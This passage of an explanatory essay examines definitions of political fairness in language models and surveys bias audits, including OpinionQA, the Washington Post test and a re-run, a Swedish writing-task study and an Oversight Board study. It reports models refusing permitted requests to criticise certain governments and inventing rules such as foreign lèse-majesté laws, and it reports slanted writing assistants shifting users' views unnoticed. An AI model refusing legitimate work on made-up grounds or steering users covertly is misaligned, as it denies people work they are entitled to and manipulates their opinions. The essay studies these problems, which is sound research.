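This argument is about practical limits, and the paper says it is not developed mathematically. The paper also allows that new standards designed for general-purpose systems might avoid these limits. The argument is a good reason to distrust a general certificate of fairness, but it doesn't show that a model must be unfair in any particular use.

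Passing a long list of tests would not certify that a model is unbiased. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups' data differ, a model can pass any finite list of tests that compare the groups' averages and still fail another. The failed test might concern something trivial, such as the time of day people send messages, so the theorem doesn't show that every model does something objectionable. Adding well-chosen tests shrinks the largest difference that could remain, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

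One reply to Anthis and colleagues, which they also favour, is to test specific uses. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) tests chatbots that answer library users' questions. Strict group fairness would require identical answers for everyone, but the paper allows a model to adjust its formality to a person's role at the university. A later audit, *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), keeps the question the same and checks whether the answers vary systematically with the user's demographic traits. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) breaks long answers into individual claims and, because a model's answers vary from run to run, tests whether answers differ more between groups than within them.

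Such audits are manageable because a library has known users and a limited range of questions. But an audit of library answers reveals little about medical advice, and the number of audits grows quickly. Ten uses, ten populations and ten traits make 1,000 combinations, not counting people who belong to several groups.

Another reply is to declare a target and check whether the model meets it. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) present a system that does this for image generators. A user who asks for pictures of doctors can choose equal shares of each skin tone, the proportions in national statistics or some other mix. The system rewrites the request in those proportions and records the target. When the target is a mix of skin tones, it also measures how far the pictures depart from it. Nizam and Davis do not claim that the system is fair in general or that any target is correct.

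A chatbot's developer could similarly declare that answers to disputed questions should match the opinions of adults in one country. Outsiders could check this claim if they also knew which kind of equality the developer meant. In the earlier example with the turn of phrase, posterior sampling exactly meets a target of 80% and 20%, but 81% of majority users get their own view, compared with only 26% of minority users.

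## Tests that tell the definitions apart, and what audits have found

If a developer says its model's answers should match national opinion, outsiders can compare the answers with a poll. Few developers state a goal that exact, but auditors can still find out which definition a model comes closest to by changing one fact about the population and seeing whether the answers change. This works because the definitions differ on which facts should affect the answers.

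### Changing how many people hold a view

Suppose a question has two answers, and everyone values the answer they favor at 1 and the other at 0. Suppose also that ordinary training starts from a model that gives both answers equally often. The table shows the percentage of outputs that should give the first answer as support for it rises.

| Target or method | 30% support | 45% support | 55% support | 70% support |
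|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority representation, average satisfaction | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional representation, personalisation | 30 | 45 | 55 | 70 |
| Even-handedness, worst-off first | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ordinary training, λ = 0.1 | 0 | 12 | 88 | 100 |

If an even-handed model covers both views in every response, the 50% is each view's share of the space.

This test can't separate every pair of targets. Majority representation and average satisfaction produce the same output when both sides care equally. Personalisation gives each view as often as its holders ask, so its total output looks proportional. Ordinary training can resemble proportional or majority representation, depending on λ, so you can't infer the developer's intention from the output.

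Testers can't change public opinion, so the test needs some other source of variation. A developer can train several copies of a small model on comparisons that differ only in how many people prefer each answer. An outside auditor has to use questions whose answers have different levels of support in polls, or one question on which opinion is split differently in several countries, and hope that no other difference explains the result.

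The auditor also needs to run each question many times. An 80% chance of telling a 45% share from a 50% share requires about 800 runs, while telling 30% from 50% requires only about 50. Closely divided issues are therefore the worst ones for telling a proportional model from an even-handed one, even though their controversy makes them natural subjects for an audit.

### Changing how much people care

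Suppose 60% of people would each gain 0.5 from their preferred answer, 40% would each gain 1.0 from theirs, and nobody gains from the other side's answer. For every hundred people, the majority's answer produces a total gain of 30 and the minority's produces 40. Majority representation therefore requires the majority's answer every time, while average satisfaction requires the minority's. If the minority's gain fell below 0.75 each, the two targets would agree.

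Whatever the stakes, a proportional model gives the minority's answer 40% of the time and an even-handed model gives it 50% of the time. A maximin model gives it 50% of the time if both groups have a stake of 0.5, but 33% if the minority's stake rises to 1.0.

Under ordinary training with λ = 0.1, the minority's answer makes up about 2% of the output if people always choose the answer they value more. Its share rises to 9% when the choice sharpness β is 5. When β is 2, the minority's answer wins 51% of the vote and makes up 63% of the output.

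An auditor who runs this test needs to know how strongly people feel. The auditor can give each person a fixed number of points to divide among several questions, so that exaggerating about one leaves fewer points for the others. None of the audits described below measured how strongly each side felt, so none can distinguish average satisfaction from majority rule.

### Adding a near-copy of an answer

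In the three-group example, adding a second wording of B put A ahead in the Borda count. The table shows how the same change affects B's total share of the output, counting both wordings, if half of each group prefers each wording. The figures for ordinary training assume that the starting model gives every listed answer equally often.

| Target or method | One wording of B | Two wordings of B |
|---|---|---|
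| Majority representation | 0% | 0% |
| Average satisfaction | 100% | 100% |
| Random dictatorship | 34% | 34% |
| Equal shares for every listed answer | 33% | 50% |
| Kim and colleagues' proportional method | 34% | 51% |
| Ordinary training, λ = 0.1 | 57% | 31% |

Under ordinary training, B loses almost half its share, even though the starting model now gives some version of B half the time instead of a third. Kim and colleagues' method gives B too large a share, because it sets a limit of 34% for each wording and so counts B's supporters twice.

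The developer needs comparisons that include both wordings and has to retrain the model with and without the reworded copy. An outside auditor can only try a rough version, such as listing the options in a prompt and then adding a reworded copy of one of them.

### Breaking the results down by group

A proportional model and a personalised one produce the same totals, so an auditor can tell them apart only by recording who received which answer. Breaking the results down by group is also the only way to test minority protection, and it exposes errors that cancel out in the total, such as when a model swaps two groups' opinions.

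The auditor needs a poll with enough people in each group, and answers the model gave to members of that group. To test for a guaranteed minimum, the auditor also needs to know how satisfied each group was with the answers.

### Comparing models with polls

The best-known early audit is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published in 2023 in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of Americans who chose it, both overall and in each of 60 demographic groups. This comparison tests proportional representation.

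The gap between the models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The models matched some groups especially poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people. These results provide little evidence about current models, but researchers still use the method. Wu and Bodhwani list later datasets such as GlobalOpinionQA, which covers opinion by country, and SubPOP, which covers parts of a population.

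One common measure of the mismatch is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the public's. Suppose people divide 50%, 30% and 20% among three answers. A model that gives them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time has a distance of 20 points. So does a model that gives them 60%, 40% and 0% of the time, although it never gives the third answer. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask for evidence that a model preserves the views people hold, in addition to a small distance.

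A different test compares a model with an average. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found a mismatch between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American. A model that always gave moderate answers could remove such a mismatch, but it would fail OpinionQA's test wherever opinion divides into two camps.

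Multiple-choice tests also miss much of what people use chatbots for. A user is more likely to ask for a speech about taxes than to ask the model to rate a statement about them, and the model's choice between fixed options may not predict what it would write in the speech.

### Asking readers to judge the slant

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, tested even-handedness as readers perceive it. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models, then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs and rate their political slant, which produced 180,126 ratings.

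Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people, including many Democrats, saw nearly every model's answer to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. One answer that readers placed on the left, from an Alibaba model, included the claim that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" but did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

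The ratings depend on where readers place the political centre. If the public moved to the right, the same answer would probably look further left, even though the model treated both sides the same way as before. Readers may also mistake an accurate statement for a slanted one. Westwood and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, because their topics involved values more than facts and members of both parties saw slant in answers on many of them. They still regard perceived slant as only one criterion among several.

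### The Washington Post test and a re-run

In June 2026, the Washington Post put the same set of questions to newer models. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. This tests whether each response is even-handed. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the percentages.

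| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok looks fairly balanced if the auditor adds up all its answers, because the totals for the two sides are close. But nearly three quarters of the answers presented only one side, so Grok looks unbalanced if the auditor examines each one.

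A one-sided answer can still agree with the majority. OpenAI's model gave an answer opposing the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup. It also gave an answer in favour of electing the president by popular vote, which more than 60% of Americans have supported in recent Pew polls. Both answers fail a test of even-handedness, but only the one on the death penalty fails a test of majority representation.

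OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that most people don't use its products this way. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, then re-ran the test, changing one condition at a time. The table gives the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
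| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's instructions didn't mention politics, so its figures don't measure a fixed property of the models. The Post told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the re-run suggests that the word "essay" may have prompted them to argue for one side, though the difference was within the margin of error. The word limit made balance harder, but 93% of Gemini's answers were balanced under the same limit.

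Dropping the fringe questions is a more debatable change. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories, and Gemini gave arguments for and against. The re-run kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This is a sensible way to find current disputes, but it means that whether a model should present the case for a view depends on how popular the view is.

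The re-run also found a lean that the Post's scoring method can't detect, because an answer can mention both sides and still recommend one of them. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave both sides' arguments 81.1% of the time, but 72.6% of its answers showed at least some preference for the left. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 100% and 29.5%. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers, so the companies' own systems were judging their older ones, although the writer checked samples by hand.

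### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks such as writing speeches, letters and social media captions. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 responses in all. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the responses into five positions from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate category for refusals.

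The neutral prompts test whether a model takes a side without being asked. The table shows the number of proposals for which one kind of response made up at least half of a model's output.

| Model | Supported the proposal | Neutral or mixed | No clear tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini | 27 | 43 | 37 |
| Claude | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 11 | 58 |
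| Grok | 50 | 9 | 48 |

No model mostly opposed any proposal, even though the proposals pointed in different political directions. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). That looks more like agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes than an ideology. Grok took the conservative side both times, scoring −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repeal.

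The wording of the prompts may explain part of this. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument in favour. When the paper appeared, two people had not finished their planned check of the automatic sorting on a sample of 540 responses.

Bruinsma and colleagues then compared each model's average position with those of the eight parties in parliament on 97 of the proposals. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52 points, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this result as good news about the models' balance.

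The distances are hard to interpret because the researchers coded every party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal and never as 0. A model that always gave a balanced answer would score 0 on every proposal, so it would be closest to the party with the mildest positions. The comparison also gives all parties the same weight, however many people vote for them. It therefore doesn't test majority or proportional representation, which would require data on Swedish voters' opinions.

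The positive and negative framings test whether models help both sides on request. Models argued against a proposal 97% to 99% of the time when asked to, and in favour 83% to 93% of the time. Since the proposals came from both left and right, this gap doesn't by itself favour the left or the right.

### Criticism of governments

An audit can also compare how a model treats different targets of criticism. The Oversight Board, which rules on content disputes on Meta's platforms, did this with governments in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models, in English and from an Australian internet address, for flyers and poems that criticised leaders and governments. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* lists the five places with restrictive speech laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and the five with permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom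 and the United States).

The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about President Trump or King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand on the grounds that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", although those laws don't apply in Australia.

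The 20-point gap is a failure of even-handedness. A developer could close it by refusing 34% of the requests about every government. That would satisfy a supporter of equal treatment, but not someone who regards criticism of rulers as a right and so objects to each refusal rather than to the gap. Neither standard depends on how popular the governments are, which the Board did not measure.

The models also gave opinions on whether people should support or protest against these governments. They were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones, often because of the danger to protesters. A single score for bias towards or against restrictive governments would hide these opposing results. The Board used few prompts and could not identify the cause, which might be the training data, deliberate restrictions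 or something else.

A model's answers can also depend on the user's language, which an audit in English alone would miss. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it replied that people don't generally consider China one, but in Chinese it said this depends on the definition of democracy.

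### One model, different verdicts

GPT-5.5's results show how much the choice of test matters. It scored 90% when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test, which compares how a model helps with requests from opposite sides, but it presented both sides in only 17% of its answers to the Post. These results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still take the left's side when a user asks for a short answer.

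Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured a similar difference in 27 older models. They had each model write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a quiz that places people on economic and social scales from −10 to +10. Each model wrote first without instructions, then as people holding each of eight extreme positions. The first essays showed the model's default position, and the second showed how much of the political map it would cover.

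| Model | Economic position | Social position | Share of the map covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 (left) | −5.1 (liberal) | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 5.6% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had one of the more left-wing defaults and the widest range of any model. DeepSeek-V2 was almost exactly in the centre by default, but it would argue for few other positions. A user who wants default answers without a lean would choose DeepSeek-V2, while Gemini would be the choice for help arguing for an unusual position.

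Two quizzes can place the same model differently. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test, but a Pew quiz placed it among "establishment liberals". Quizzes also work badly when a model refuses to answer, as Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly did. A supporter of neutrality might count that as a pass, but it leaves no answers to compare with public opinion.

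### What people say they want

These audits measure what models do, but they can't show which definition a model ought to meet. A supporter of majority rule and a supporter of even-handedness could accept every number above and still disagree about which models are biased. Evidence about what people want is more directly relevant to that question, though people could also be wrong about what is fair.

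When Westwood and colleagues instructed models to take a neutral stance, the answers contained more ambivalence and people saw less slant in them. Harrison reports that people also trusted these answers more and thought they were better. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Hall, one of the researchers, told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views.

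In a slightly different result, Stray and colleagues found that each side approved of a balanced answer a little less than of one written from its own perspective. Their participants rated one response at a time, while Westwood and colleagues' participants compared answers side by side, which may make a one-sided answer's omissions easier to notice. Both studies suggest that a developer loses little approval by making answers balanced, and neither shows that people dislike hearing their own views.

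The evidence for even-handedness over proportional representation is much weaker. People in these studies compared balanced answers with slanted ones, but not with answers that gave each view space in proportion to its support. On an evenly divided issue, a proportional answer would look almost the same as an even-handed one. A better experiment would use questions that divide the public 90% to 10%, tell readers about the split, and ask them to choose between an answer that gives both views equal space and one that gives the majority view nine times as much. To test majority rule as well, it could add an answer that gives only the majority view.

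Some people might prefer a model that shares their outlook. Schaul recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 for letting users personalise ChatGPT because "neutral" means different things to different people. However, in a Swedish survey reported in The Local's *Nine in ten Swedes believe AI generated fake images will influence election* (2026), more than 40% thought AI would reduce people's understanding of their opponents by confirming what they already believe, while 7% thought it would increase understanding. The question was about AI's effect on people in general, so someone worried about that effect could still want a personalised chatbot.

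Even a survey with good questions can't settle the matter. If 60% of people wanted a balanced model and 40% wanted one that shares their views, a majority vote would give everyone the balanced model, while personalisation would give each person the kind they wanted.

### What slant does to opinions and trust

Users may not notice a model's slant, and warning them may not stop it from influencing them. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant that favoured one side. According to the summary in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice the bias or its influence. The assistant had a stronger effect than similar suggestions presented as fixed text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they used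 the assistant, did not reduce the effect.

The failure of the warnings counts against relying on labels, which Fisher and colleagues include among their approximations to neutrality and which the US procurement rule allows for. The experiments also raise a problem for random dictatorship. A proportional model that gives 51% of users one side's case and 49% the other's may push individual users toward whichever side they are shown, even if the pushes nearly cancel out across the population. A response that includes both views should reduce that risk, whether it divides the space equally or in proportion to support.

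Distrust of AI may already limit the damage in politics. Schaul reports on a March 2026 survey by the Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs. Few Americans in the survey used AI directly to understand politics, although nearly half used it at least occasionally for news. Westwood told the Post that neither Democrats nor Republicans trust AI to be neutral. But people who never ask a chatbot about politics still read text that chatbots helped to write, and they may not know it.
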